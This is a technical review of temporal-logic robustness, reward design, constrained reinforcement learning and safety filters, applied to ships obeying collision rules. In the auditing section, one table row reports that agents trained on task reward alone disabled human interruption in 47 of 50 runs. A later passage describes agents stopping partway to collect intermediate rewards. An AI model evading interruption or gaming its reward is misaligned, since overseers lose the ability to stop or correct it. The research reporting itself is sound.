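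If the largest possible excess is subtracted from the log-sum-exp score, a positive score guarantees that the ship kept the rule. However, the waiting time gradually obscures the violation, so the score gives an optimizer less guidance on how to remove it. A generalized mean averages over all time steps and always has the correct sign, but its size does not guarantee a margin. With order (0, 1), the violation almost disappears from the score. Averaging can still be useful in a search, and *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) introduced averaged temporal operators for that purpose.

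Damera and colleagues propose sparsemax, which counts only values within a certain distance of the extreme and ignores the rest. On a 40-second task, it typically reached a compliant motion after one update, whereas the corrected log-sum-exp needed 17. A follow-up paper, *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026), used the ignored values to save computation and solved planning problems up to 27 times faster. However, sparsemax rejects trajectories that comply by a small margin, and it gives no warning about a moment that is just outside its threshold and about to become critical.

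Müller and colleagues keep the exact minimum and maximum. Their algorithms for finding violations only compare the scores of complete scenarios and need no derivatives, so smoothing would help them less than it helps a trajectory optimizer.

### Rules that never applied

Vacuous satisfaction remains a problem when compliance is measured by robustness. Robustness also adds another problem, because the wrong part of the rule can determine the size of a violation.

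Suppose the northbound ship holds its course. The crossing rule applies from the time step at which the collision risk is about to arise. At that step the risk is absent by only 1.4 seconds, the smallest margin in the "if" part. The "then" part scores −23. An if-then formula takes the larger of −1.4 and −23, so the whole rule scores −1.4. The violation looks slight because a small change in the encounter would have kept the rule from applying. The rule would still score −1.4 if the ship turned 12 degrees after the first minute, so the score doesn't measure how badly the ship maneuvered.

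*Interface-aware STL*, which Ferrère and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats the "if" and "then" parts of a rule separately, and *RTAMT* (2020) defines a measure for each. *Output robustness* measures the "then" part. The program computes it by replacing every margin in the "if" part with plus or minus infinity, according to the margin's sign, so these margins can no longer determine the size of a violation. If the rule never applied, output robustness is plus infinity. *Input robustness*, also known as input vacuity, measures how far the situation was from triggering the rule. The program computes it by replacing the margins in the "then" part with zero.

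Yamaguchi and colleagues show the difference with a rule that whenever a request signal reaches 3, a grant signal must reach 3 within five time units. In one case, the request peaks 1 unit below its threshold. Ordinary robustness is +1, which looks like modest compliance. Output robustness is infinite because the rule never applied, and input robustness is +1 because a request 1 unit stronger would have triggered it. In another case, the request exceeds its threshold by 1 and the grant falls 2 short. Ordinary robustness is −1, but output robustness is −2, which matches the grant's shortfall. For the northbound ship, output robustness is −23 seconds without a turn and −11 seconds with the late 12-degree turn.

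Under the original definition, the input robustness of an if-then rule cannot fall below zero, but Müller and colleagues report an average of −7.2 for one set of scenarios. Their figures make sense if they simply reverse the sign of the "if" part's margin, so that a negative value means the rule clearly applied. Input robustness values from different papers may therefore not be comparable unless the papers use the same definition.

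The policy that Müller and colleagues trained without falsification obeyed the give-way rules in 95.7 percent of randomly generated test scenarios. But a rule applied in only 21 percent of the scenarios, and in those the policy complied 78.3 percent of the time. The second rate is more informative about the policy's maneuvers, but it excludes scenarios in which the ship turned early enough to prevent an encounter. A fair report needs both rates and the *engagement*, the share of scenarios in which a rule applied.

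### Auditing why a policy complies

A policy may avoid triggering a rule's "if" condition because its surroundings leave no other option, or because training led it to. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) proposes an audit to distinguish these cases. Its main example is FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani adds a rule that an agent entering a square called "act" must later visit one called "reset". One eight-move route visits both squares, and another of the same length also satisfies the rule because it never enters "act".

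The audit checks whether each successful run would still satisfy the formula if "reset" were impossible, which turns the added rule into a ban on entering "act". If so, the reset requirement played no part in that run's success. The *conditional vacuity* of a policy is the share of its successful runs for which this is true. Bacchiani then calculates the lowest vacuity that any sufficiently compliant policy could achieve, and compares each policy with others that have nearly the same success rate and task reward.

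On FrozenLake, the lowest possible vacuity was zero, so nothing forced an agent to avoid "act". Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards. Agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula at the end had a vacuity 0.24 higher on average than comparable agents. Those also given feedback on their progress toward satisfying it had a vacuity 0.17 lower. For agents trained on the ordinary task reward, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The form of the reward therefore affected whether agents used the reset requirement, even though their success rates and task rewards matched.

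Other tasks gave different explanations:

| Task | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| Taxi, with a duty to visit a maintenance stop after a warning | Every trained agent avoided the warning, so none showed that it would make the visit |
| OfficeWorld, with a free choice between collecting coffee or mail first | Each option went unused in about half the runs, with no clear link to the reward |
| Safe Interruptibility, with a button that disables human interruption | Agents trained on task reward alone pressed it in 47 of 50 runs; agents trained on either formula-based reward never did |
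| A 9-by-9 grid with colored squares to visit and bombs to avoid | Progress feedback produced a compliant policy in 28 of 28 runs; the other two rewards produced none |

Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, retraining and comparing the policies can give a misleading answer about whether the clause influenced training. If some policy satisfies the stronger formula with certainty, it is also optimal for the weaker one, so both training runs may end at the same policy, and any difference between them may be chance. Bacchiani also found 4,526 places in 173 published specifications where such a change was possible, but only 631 of them passed a basic validity check. A better experiment gave two groups of agents incompatible goals: one had to visit "act" and the other had to avoid it. All 100 agents learned their assigned goal, and the two groups behaved very differently, which shows that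 a specification's influence can be measured when the comparison is sound.

These are small grids on which a computer can calculate the best policy exactly. For a ship, which moves continuously, researchers would have to estimate the same quantities from samples. The counterfactual test transfers easily to ships. If a 20-degree turn were impossible, the crossing rule would forbid any crossing that lasts a minute, so the test would identify the voyages in which the ship had to give way.

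Bacchiani recommends choosing or retraining toward the policy that exercises a clause, and adding tests that force the situation the clause covers. The first recommendation is a poor fit for ships, because a crew that alters course before a risk of collision develops is practicing good seamanship. The second applies directly, because a policy that usually avoids crossings will still be forced into them by other ships.

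## Rewarding rule compliance

Designers can include compliance with the collision rules in a learning ship's reward. In ship studies, researchers have long designed this reward term by hand, based on the geometry of each encounter. A temporal-logic formula can supply the term instead, but the reward for a maneuver then arrives minutes after the ship should have started it.

### Rewards built from geometry

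Many measures of collision risk start from the *closest point of approach*, the moment when two ships would be nearest each other if both held course and speed. If p is the other ship's position relative to the ego vessel and v is its relative velocity, that moment is t = −(p · v) / |v|² seconds ahead, and the distance between the ships would then be |p + vt|. Waltz and Okhrin combine this idea with a *ship domain*, an area around a ship that others should stay out of, and use the resulting risk measure to train a simulated 320-meter tanker.

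A penalty that grows as the predicted distance shrinks gives the policy feedback at every time step, but it does not distinguish starboard turns from port turns. At the start of the crossing between the northbound and westbound ships, a 30-degree turn by the northbound ship in either direction leads to a closest approach of 1.83 km. This occurs about 9 minutes after a starboard turn and about 15 minutes after a port turn. A measure that treats a later approach as less risky therefore favors the port turn, which takes the northbound ship across the other's bow, a maneuver it should avoid under Rule 15.

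Designers therefore add separate reward terms for the COLREGs, as Waltz and Okhrin did. Their policy reached its destination, avoided collisions and obeyed the rules in every test they ran, including the Imazu problems, a standard set of encounters from 1987. Earlier studies simplified the problem more. Waltz and Okhrin point out that Chun and colleagues (2021) considered only the ship with the highest collision risk. Meyer and colleagues (2020) gave their policy distance readings from simulated laser beams instead of AIS data. Müller and colleagues note that the other ships in both studies never reacted to the ego vessel. Conventional planners that take account of the COLREGs already existed, so Heiberg and colleagues (2022) seem to overstate the difficulty when they call following a path while obeying the COLREGs infeasible for traditional control methods.

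A purely geometric reward term depends only on the present moment. It can penalize a port turn while another ship is on the starboard side, but it cannot account for how long the ego vessel has been on a collision course or how far its heading has changed since the encounter began, both of which the crossing rule requires. A designer can add timers and stored headings by hand, but that amounts to writing part of the temporal formula in another form, without a clear statement of the rule that others could check.

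### Why robustness is an awkward reward

Robustness seems well suited to serve as a reward because it is already a number that rises as a voyage gets closer to compliance. The simplest method is to let an episode finish, compute the robustness of the whole voyage and add it to the last reward. Li, Vasile and Belta introduced a reward of this kind in 2017. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, object that such a reward requires the complete record, so it doesn't address sparse feedback in long tasks. In an 80-step episode, a policy that fails to turn at step 20 might get its only feedback 60 steps later, as one number that also reflects everything else the ship did.

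The second difficulty is that rewards for rule compliance can violate the *Markov property*, the assumption in standard RL algorithms that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Suppose that two ships are in the same position, both heading 20 degrees east of north, 100 seconds after a crossing began. One was heading due north at the start and has turned 20 degrees, while the other has been on its present heading all along. Their current states are identical, but only the first has made the required turn, so they can expect different rewards even if they act identically from now on. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) warn in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* that this dependence on the past can destabilize learning and even cause some algorithms to diverge.

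### Giving the policy a memory

Aksaray and colleagues dealt with this in 2016 by including a segment of the recent past in the state. For the crossing rule, which covers 210 seconds, the policy would need 15 observations taken 15 seconds apart. Müller and colleagues use eleven numbers for each observation, so the policy would have 165 inputs, which a neural network can handle easily. The longer state is a much greater problem for algorithms that divide the state into cells and learn a value for each. If one observation could fall into any of 100 cells, a sequence of 15 would have 10³⁰ possible combinations.

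In *TGPO*, Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) tested the 2016 method on simulated robots. For a point moving in a plane, it satisfied the specification in 84.1 percent of cases, close to the 87.5 percent achieved by their own method. Its success rate fell sharply for more complicated robots and for tasks several times as long. Ship rules have short time windows, so the drop on longer tasks may matter less at sea.

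A more compact memory stores only flags that record which parts of the formula the agent has already satisfied. Venkataraman and colleagues proposed this in 2020 for formulas with at most two layers of temporal operators. The crossing rule has two layers, an outer *always* and the time-limited operators inside it, so a scheme like this might be enough.

#### Scoring an unfinished voyage

Memory does not make the feedback arrive sooner, but an algorithm can also calculate a *robustness interval* before the final score is known. This is the range in which the score must lie given what has happened so far. Suppose that 100 seconds after a crossing begins, the northbound ship has turned 12 degrees. If it turned no further, its score for the turning requirement would be −9 seconds, which is the lower end of the interval. The upper end is still positive because the ship has another 35 seconds to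 complete the turn. If it has turned no further by 135 seconds, the interval shrinks to −9 alone and the violation is certain.

Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use such intervals during training. They advise against rewarding the running score of a formula that covers a whole episode, because that score gives little information about the outcome until the episode ends. They prefer formulas with short time windows, which describe events such as "the car has been too close to the one in front for ten steps".

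Adalat and Belardinelli use a simpler logic, in which every formula has a value between 0 and 1. It has no time limits, so it can express that a ship must eventually turn but not that it must turn within 75 seconds. Their program keeps the lowest value so far for each *always* operator and the highest so far for each *eventually* operator, which lets it return a reward at every step.

#### Reward machines

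A *reward machine* is a small set of stages and transitions that a program tracks alongside the simulator. Events in the simulation trigger the transitions, and each transition carries a reward. A machine for the crossing rule might move from "no duty" to "must give way" once a crossing has lasted 60 seconds, and then to "turned" and "clear". If the policy receives the current stage as an input, it doesn't have to infer the ship's progress from past observations.

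Gómez Ruiz and colleagues trigger the transitions of a reward machine with STL formulas. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in a grid world and then open a door. The researchers trained five agents with a reward machine and five with ordinary PPO on each of seven grid sizes. On the largest grid, agents with the machine averaged a reward of 0.98 and 27 steps per episode, compared with 0.20 and 926 steps for ordinary PPO. The published means and spreads imply that ordinary PPO solved the task in one of five runs on the largest grid, in all five on the second smallest and in only one on the smallest, so the comparison depends heavily on chance in individual runs. Agents with the machine also received an intermediate reward for picking up the key, so the test does not separate the benefit of remembering progress from that of more frequent rewards.

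In the same study, such intermediate rewards led some agents to stop partway through a task. An agent balancing a pole on a cart had to visit region A and then move to region B. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 while in B. Some agents reached A and stayed on that side, collecting 2 points per step, and finished with totals of around 800 instead of about 3,000. The researchers then added a formula that ended the episode if the cart had stayed on the wrong side for 300 steps. With this change, all ten agents learned to reach B. A ship rewarded for every minute without a violation could similarly learn to wait far from traffic.

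Gómez Ruiz and colleagues write each machine by hand. Bozkurt and colleagues derive theirs from the STL formula in three steps:

1. A program translates the formula into a *timed automaton*, a diagram of stages with a clock that transitions can test or reset. When the formula creates a new duty, the automaton splits into two copies. One resets its clock and tracks that duty, while the other continues to watch for further ones.
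2. The machine lists the stage and clock reading of every active copy, and the policy receives this list along with the ordinary state. The list restores the Markov property.
3. At each step the machine pays a reward in proportion to the share of copies in accepting stages, in which nothing has gone wrong so far. With suitable discounting the largest possible total is 1, and Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy that achieves it satisfies the formula with probability 1.

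The method accounts for margins by treating the agent's position as if it were measured with noise. If an agent must stay between positions 3 and 5 and is at 3.1, the machine might give it a 0.6 probability of being inside and divide its weight between the copies accordingly. An agent near the edge therefore receives less reward than one in the middle.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on a cart with a pole and four simulated robot arms or hands. The agent had to move some part, such as a fingertip, to one side and then to the other without going too far. A harder version also required it to return to the center within 30 steps of each visit. The comparison agents used PPO with running robustness as the reward. Their memory of the past was either the last 5, 50 or 500 signal values or a *recurrent network*, which carries information from step to step. On the easier task, the agent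 with the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100 percent, and the other agents came close on only one of the five systems. On the harter version, the other agents did much worse, while the agent with the reward machine stayed at or near the optimum.

This result matters for ships because the give-way rules consist largely of time limits. It suggests that access to the past may not be enough for a network to learn when a deadline began. But the two groups of agents differed in both reward and memory, so the experiment does not show which difference caused the result. The list of copies can also overflow, since it held at most 50 entries in these tests, but a ship would need very few with one other ship and duties that last 210 seconds.

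#### Learning the memory

The automaton can become impractically large for long formulas. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) replaces the automaton with a second neural network that reads the history and predicts whether the agent will eventually satisfy the formula. The policy receives the features used to make this prediction. In simulated tasks with a four-legged robot, the method outperformed baselines that use an explicit automaton.

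Brozovich and colleagues prove that the features can replace the automaton's stage if different stages lead to clearly different chances of success. That condition may become harder to meet as the policy improves. A ship that has just incurred a duty needs to steer differently from one that has already fulfilled it, but if the policy almost always complies, both have a chance of success near 100 percent.

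### Fixing the times in advance

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "eventually", which doesn't specify when the agent should act. Meng and colleagues set the times before the episode starts. If a robot must visit both A and B within 160 steps, their program might schedule A for step 35 and B for step 120. The formula then becomes a series of ordinary goals, along with areas the robot must avoid. The agent receives a reward for being close to the current goal, bonuses for reaching each goal and for completing them all, and a penalty for entering a forbidden area. The reward also includes the final robustness.

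To find a good schedule, the program uses the *critic*, the part of PPO that estimates future reward. It tries many schedules, concentrating on those with high estimates, and trains the policy on them. After training, it executes the most promising schedule once.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on five simulated systems with ten formulas each, and trained every agent with seven random seeds. It succeeded in 86.5 percent of cases with a quadrotor drone and 61.6 percent with a four-legged robot, while most comparison methods stayed below 10 percent on both. The test favored the comparison methods, because each had ten attempts per starting position and only the best one counted.

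The researchers also removed parts of the reward to see which ones mattered, using the point that moves in a plane:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Final robustness only | 11.7% |
| Robustness and penalty for forbidden areas | 46.9% |
| Robustness, penalty and bonus for each goal | 49.8% |
| Robustness, penalty and distance to the current goal | 84.6% |
| All terms | 89.0% |

The agent in the first row received the time and its progress through the goals as input, so a lack of memory does not explain its failure. Rewarding robustness at the end of the episode gave too little guidance, even for the easiest system in the study. Most of the improvement came from the distance term, an ordinary hand-designed reward that can be used once the schedule is fixed.

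The method is seriously limited for the give-way rules because Meng and colleagues exclude formulas that contain "or" and those that place *eventually* inside *always*. The crossing rule has both features, since its if-then form contains an implicit "or" and it must hold whenever a crossing begins. A ship also cannot schedule a turn at the outset, as a robot can schedule a visit to A, because the encounter depends on what another crew does.

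Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, go further and define a region for every moment, which together form a *spatiotemporal tube*. Any trajectory that stays inside the tube from start to finish satisfies the formula. For a round tube with center c(t) and radius R(t), the reward for being at position x at time t is k · (R(t) − |x − c(t)|), where k is a positive constant. The reward is largest at the center, zero at the edge and negative outside. The policy needs only the current state and the time, so it doesn't have to remember earlier states.

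The researchers applied the method to a wheeled robot, a cart with a pole, and a spacecraft. Constructing the tubes took one second to one minute, and training took 15 minutes to an hour. They show trajectories that satisfy the specifications but give no success rates. They compare most rival methods by features, not by experiment. In the direct comparison, on the spacecraft, an earlier tube controller required more force than the actuators could supply, while the learned policy stayed within the limit.

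The cart briefly left its tube during one maneuver and then returned. Jagabathula and colleagues present the recovery as an advantage over controllers that break down outside the tube, though they acknowledge that such an excursion could cause a collision in other settings. Excursions can happen because the penalty for a step slightly outside the tube is no larger than the reward for a step equally far inside it. A policy can therefore accept a short excursion to reach a better position later. At sea, a program would also have to construct a new tube whenever the other ship changed course.

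### The delayed penalty in the ship study

Müller and colleagues use none of these methods in their reward. They compute robustness to search for difficult scenarios, but the reward contains only a fixed penalty for a broken give-way rule. They add it to six other terms:

| Term | When it applies | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Every step | +0.0003 per meter closer to the destination |
| Heading | Every step outside a lasting encounter | −0.1 × (1 − cosine of the angle between heading and destination) |
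| Speed | Below 7.5 or above 10 m/s | −0.05 for each m/s outside this range |
| Control effort | Every step | −0.05 × squared size of the control input |
| Arrival | Within 300 m of the destination | +3 |
| Overlap of the protected circles | Once, at the end of the episode | Fixed penalty |
| Broken give-way rule | 210 seconds after the encounter begins | Fixed penalty |

Each of the two fixed penalties is at least as large as the reward for arriving.

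The full crossing rule begins with the operator *always*, so a program can confirm that a ship obeyed it only at the end of the voyage. Müller and colleagues remove this operator and check the rest of the formula separately for each time step. Each check covers 210 seconds (60 + 2 × 75), or 14 steps, after which the simulator applies the penalty if the ship did not fulfill its duty. An encounter normally produces at most one penalty, because the formula creates a duty only at the step where the encounter begins.

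A penalty that arrives 14 steps late keeps 87 percent of its value under the discount factor of 0.99, but it is hard to connect to the decision that caused it. PPO evaluates an action partly by the rewards that followed and partly by the critic's predictions. With this study's settings, an unexpected penalty 14 steps after an action counts at only about 20 percent of its weight in that evaluation. The critic therefore has to learn to predict the penalty soon after the ship misses its chance to turn. The policy and the critic share a recurrent layer, which can in principle store when the encounter began and which way the ship was heading.

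Some penalties come later than necessary. A ship that has not turned 20 degrees after 135 seconds has already broken the rule, but the penalty comes 75 seconds later. A robustness interval would let the simulator apply the penalty at once.

In some encounters, the rule penalty may come too late to matter. If both ships in the crossing example hold their course, their protected circles touch about 250 seconds after the collision risk arises, so the rule penalty, which applies after 210 seconds, comes first. If the ego vessel instead overtakes a slower ship directly ahead, closing at 7 meters per second, the risk arises at a distance of 2.9 km and the circles touch after about 163 seconds. The episode ends before the rule penalty applies, so the policy has to learn to give way from the penalty for overlapping circles.

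### Why choose a yes-or-no penalty?

Müller and colleagues explain the delay but not why they leave robustness out of the reward. There are several plausible reasons. The northbound ship that never turned scored only −1.4 seconds on the whole rule, and a penalty that small would hardly have discouraged the violation. Output robustness would reflect the missing turn, but it is infinite when no rule applies, so it would need a special case. Any reward that keeps rising with the margin also encourages unnecessarily large turns, which take the ship further off its route. A fixed penalty is easier to weigh against the reward for arriving.

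The disadvantage is that the policy gets no signal early in training that a 19-degree turn was nearly right. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Bozkurt and colleagues compared their reward machine, which uses margins, with a version that uses only yes-or-no conditions. Satisfaction rates generally differed little, and using margins mainly produced behavior that satisfied the formula by a larger amount.

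Adalat and Belardinelli found larger differences on some tasks. They trained agents in 12 simple environments with three kinds of reward: yes-or-no formulas, graded formulas valued between 0 and 1, and the environments' original handmade rewards. They measured how much of the task the agents completed, averaged over training. The graded formulas did better than the yes-or-no ones in 11 environments. In Acrobot, where an agent has to swing up a two-part pendulum, the graded formulas scored 94.8 percent and the yes-or-no ones 4.8 percent. In most of the grid worlds, the two scored within about one percentage point of each other. The handmade rewards scored highest in nine environments.

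These figures are probably somewhat biased toward graded formulas. In the cart-pole task, for example, the completion score is the average of the same two quantities that the graded reward uses. Still, a yes-or-no reward can fail badly when random actions almost never satisfy the formula, as it did in Acrobot. This is less of a problem for a ship, because a policy that tries different actions can easily find a 20-degree turn. Ending the collision risk in time takes a larger and more sustained maneuver, so graded feedback might help more with that part of the rule.

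### When breaking a rule pays

Because the reward is a sum, a policy gains by breaking a rule whenever compliance would lose it more reward than the penalty would. With the weights of Müller and colleagues, this should seldom happen in an ordinary crossing. Suppose the northbound ship is 6 km from its destination when the encounter begins. It turns 56 degrees to starboard, holds that course for four minutes and then heads for the destination again, all at 7.5 meters per second. The detour adds about 1 km, or nine steps. The progress reward depends only on how much closer the ship gets in total, so the detour reduces it only through discounting. After discounting, the ship loses roughly 0.3 points of progress and arrival reward, while the penalty for ignoring the rule is worth at least 2.6. Even if the detour made the ship miss the 20-minute limit, it would lose only about 1.8 points of arrival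 reward.

Nevertheless, the policy trained without falsification did not always give way, and it reached its destination in only 75 percent of the random test scenarios. Müller and colleagues attribute the cases without any maneuver to the policy having prioritized the destination at the risk of collision. The calculation above suggests that the reward weights are not the whole explanation. The policy had probably not learned the consequences of its choices well enough, because it rarely had to give way in training and the penalties came late.

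A fixed penalty also weakens the incentive to turn once a ship can no longer comply. A ship that has missed the deadline for its turn receives the penalty whatever it does next, so only the penalty for overlapping circles still encourages the late turn that good seamanship requires. The heading term similarly favors waiting, though only slightly. It does not apply during a lasting encounter, but it applies in full to a ship that turns early enough to prevent the encounter. A 30-degree turn reduces the reward by about 0.013 points per step.

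Raising the rule penalty would make violations less attractive, but it would also strengthen the incentive to avoid other ships altogether, even if that meant never arriving. The designer has to find a suitable weight by trial and error, and a weight that works for one mix of encounters may not work for another. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues found in a highway simulation that changing the weight on lane choice changed how often the trained car returned to the right-hand lane.

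Adalat and Belardinelli avoid part of this trade-off with a veto, which sets every later reward in the episode to zero or a fixed negative number once an agent violates a safety formula. A ship that broke a give-way rule would then gain nothing by reaching its destination. But the veto also removes any incentive to steer well for the rest of the voyage, and if it sets later rewards to zero, a ship that expects mostly penalties ahead would benefit from a violation. Lagrangian methods keep the weighted sum but adjust the weight automatically during training until violations fall to a limit the designer has chosen.

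## Constraining the policy instead of rewarding it

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the designer sets a limit on violations, and the training algorithm finds the penalty for them. The problem is to maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, C(π) is its expected number of violations per voyage, and d is the limit.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

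Lagrangian methods combine the reward and the constraint in one expression:

```
L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (C(π) − d),   with λ ≥ 0
```

The multiplier λ acts as the penalty for one violation. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and L falls without bound as λ grows. If a policy keeps to the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals J(π). The policy that maximizes this lowest value of L is therefore the one with the highest J(π) within the limit.

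To approach it, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and moving λ a small step in the direction that lowers L. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(C(π) − d), so a step of size η gives the update

```
λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C(π) − d))
```

Suppose the limit is 0.01 violations per voyage, η is 20 and λ starts at 3. The policy that Müller and colleagues trained without falsification broke a give-way rule in 4.3 percent of random test scenarios. If a training batch had 0.043 violations per voyage, the update would raise λ to 3 + 20 × 0.033 = 3.66. The larger penalty makes the next policy give way more often. If that policy's rate is 0.006, the second update lowers λ to 3.66 − 20 × 0.004 = 3.58. Because λ rises only after violations have occurred, the violation rate can swing above and below the limit before it settles.

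### An STL formula as the constraint

Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, use this method for tasks such as minimizing fuel use while satisfying an STL formula. They use one reward for performance and another for the formula, and train a separate critic for each. The constraint requires the expected total of the formula reward to stay above a threshold.

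For a formula "always φ", the program checks φ at each step over the most recent stretch of states. The formula reward is −e^(−β) if φ holds and −1 if it does not. With β = 5, the reward when φ holds is about −0.007, so the total is roughly minus the number of failed checks. The reward depends only on the sign of the robustness, as with the fixed penalty of Müller and colleagues.

To handle deadlines, the policy receives either the whole stretch of past states or a few flags. The flag for an *eventually* condition records how recently the condition was true, and the flag for an *always* condition records how long it has held. Ikemoto and Ushio show that the flags preserve the Markov property if all the time windows end at the same time. The crossing rule has deadlines at 135 and 210 seconds, so the policy would need either adapted flags or the whole stretch of past states.

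Training has two phases. The agent first learns from the formula reward alone, because an agent that also pursues performance may collect too few examples of compliance early on. It then learns to perform well under the constraint. This order is risky for give-way rules, which a ship can satisfy vacuously by never being in a situation where it must give way. With no reward for arriving in the first phase, the easiest way to comply is to stay away from traffic, so the ship may get little practice in giving way.

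### What a limit on the average allows

The policy in the example above would already meet a limit of 0.05 violations per voyage, although it failed in 21.7 percent of the scenarios in which a give-way rule applied. The many voyages without an encounter lower the average. If a rule applied in 60 percent of voyages instead of about 20 percent, the same failure rate would produce violations in 13 percent of voyages.

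Counting violations per encounter would remove the dilution, but a policy could still meet the limit while mishandling every encounter of one uncommon type. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to limits on expected cost because they permit rare catastrophic failures on individual runs. It requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero, and achieves this by checking every action before the agent carries it out.

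### Three ways to handle an unsafe turn

A *safety filter* checks a policy's actions and changes them if necessary. Suppose the northbound and westbound ships are 4.2 km apart on their collision course, and the northbound ship's policy selects a 30-degree turn to starboard. If both ships then held course and speed, they would pass 1.1 km apart, and their protected circles, each with a radius of 900 meters, would overlap. The northbound ship has to turn at least 51 degrees to avoid this (ignoring the time the turn takes).

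- With *action replacement*, the filter discards the proposal and substitutes a maneuver that it has already verified, such as a 90-degree turn to starboard.
- With *action projection*, the filter changes the proposal as little as possible, so the ship turns 51 degrees.
- With *action masking*, the check comes before the choice. If the available turns are multiples of 15 degrees up to 90, the policy can choose only 60, 75 or 90 degrees to starboard.

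Projection keeps the action close to what the policy proposed, but the nearest safe action can still break the collision rules. If the policy had proposed a turn of 20 degrees to port, a filter that checks only for collisions would increase it to 51 degrees to port. The circles would stay apart, but the northbound ship would pass ahead of the other, contrary to Rule 15.

### Control barrier functions

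Many projection filters use a *control barrier function*, a safety margin h that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter allows only controls that satisfy

```
dh/dt ≥ −α · h
```

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but the permitted rate falls in proportion to what is left, and at zero the margin may not shrink at all. For a controller that acts in time steps of length Δt, the corresponding condition is h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · h(now). A system that starts with a nonnegative margin therefore keeps one.

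In the crossing, let h be the distance between the ships minus 1.8 km, which gives a margin of 2,443 meters. With α set to 0.004 per second, the ships may close at up to 9.8 meters per second. They are closing at 10.6, so the filter has to act. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give a formula for the smallest correction when a controller can set the velocity v directly:

```
v_safe = v + (b − a·v) · a / |a|²
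```

Here a is the direction in which h grows fastest, and b is the lowest permitted value of a·v. For the northbound ship, a points southwest, directly away from the other ship. The westbound ship contributes 5.3 meters per second of the permitted closing speed, leaving 4.5 for the northbound ship, so b is −4.5. The northbound ship's current velocity gives a·v = −5.3, so the filter adds about 0.8 meters per second toward the southwest. This slows the ship from 7.5 to 6.9 meters per second and turns it 5 degrees to port.

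This correction satisfies the barrier condition but is poor seamanship. A starboard turn would at first bring the ships together faster, because the northbound ship would head toward the other ship's current position to pass behind it. A barrier based on distance therefore discourages the turn that the crossing rule requires. The correction is also too small for the other crew to notice, because projection filters intervene as little as possible. The COLREGs require a give-way vessel to take substantial action.

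The guarantee also requires an accurate model of how the controls affect the margin, and in every safe state at least one available control must satisfy the condition. This is hard to achieve for real ships because they cannot change velocity instantly.

### What a policy learns from its filter

If a filter corrects every dangerous action during training, the policy may never learn to avoid such actions itself. Yang and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained policies with a barrier filter, with a reward that penalizes proposals that violate the barrier condition or need correction, with both, and with neither. Each success rate comes from 1,000 random test environments:

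| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the filter alone depended on it so heavily that it did worse than the policy with no safety training once the filter was removed. Most of the success without a filter seems to come from the barrier reward, since adding the filter in training raised the success rate by less than one percentage point. The filter's contribution was clearer when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion. The combination then succeeded 91.7 percent of the time, compared with 87.6 percent for the reward alone. The researchers also trained a humanoid robot with the combined method. Without a filter during operation, it avoided obstacles even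 when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed stairs 30 centimeters high.

*Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) uses a barrier only as a reward. In its simulation, connected cars share their positions and speeds as they cross a multi-lane intersection. At each step, the program checks the cars' chosen actions against the barrier condition and penalizes any shortfall. The researchers compared this reward with one based on distance and one based on *time to collision*, the time until two cars would collide if neither changed velocity. They scored each policy over 60 seconds as the number of cars that got through, minus collisions and a small penalty for rough driving.

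The barrier reward averaged 7.2 across all the settings tested, compared with −2.3 for time to collision and −2.8 for distance. With the best settings for each, the scores were 8.5, 7.7 and 4.5, respectively. The barrier reward's main advantage over time to collision was therefore that it needed less tuning.

### Looking far enough ahead

A barrier condition that looks only one step ahead can lead a vehicle into a situation with no safe control left. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h toward a stationary one, and the condition lets the gap shrink by up to 20 percent in each step of 0.1 seconds. The car covers 1.4 meters per step, so it may keep its speed until the gap is 7 meters. It can then no longer avoid a collision by braking, because it needs 16 meters to stop at a braking rate of 6 meters per second squared.

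*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) solves this by basing the barrier on a prediction of what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route. The margin is the smallest clearance in that prediction. If it is nonnegative, braking is a safe option now and remains one at every later step. The filter can therefore always find a permitted control, a property called *recursive feasibility*. The proof assumes that the vehicles move exactly as modeled, start in a state from which they can still avoid a collision, and share their positions and routes without delay.

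The researchers applied several filters to ten deliberately unsafe policies on maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection. Without a filter, the vehicles had 1.39 collisions per kilometer. With one-step filters, they had between 0.25 and 1.22. Every filter that checked a braking maneuver prevented all collisions. One of these, which used action replacement, switched a vehicle to its emergency maneuver 65.7 times per 1,000 vehicle steps, while the new projection filter did so 3.3 times. However, about the same number of vehicles got through with either filter.

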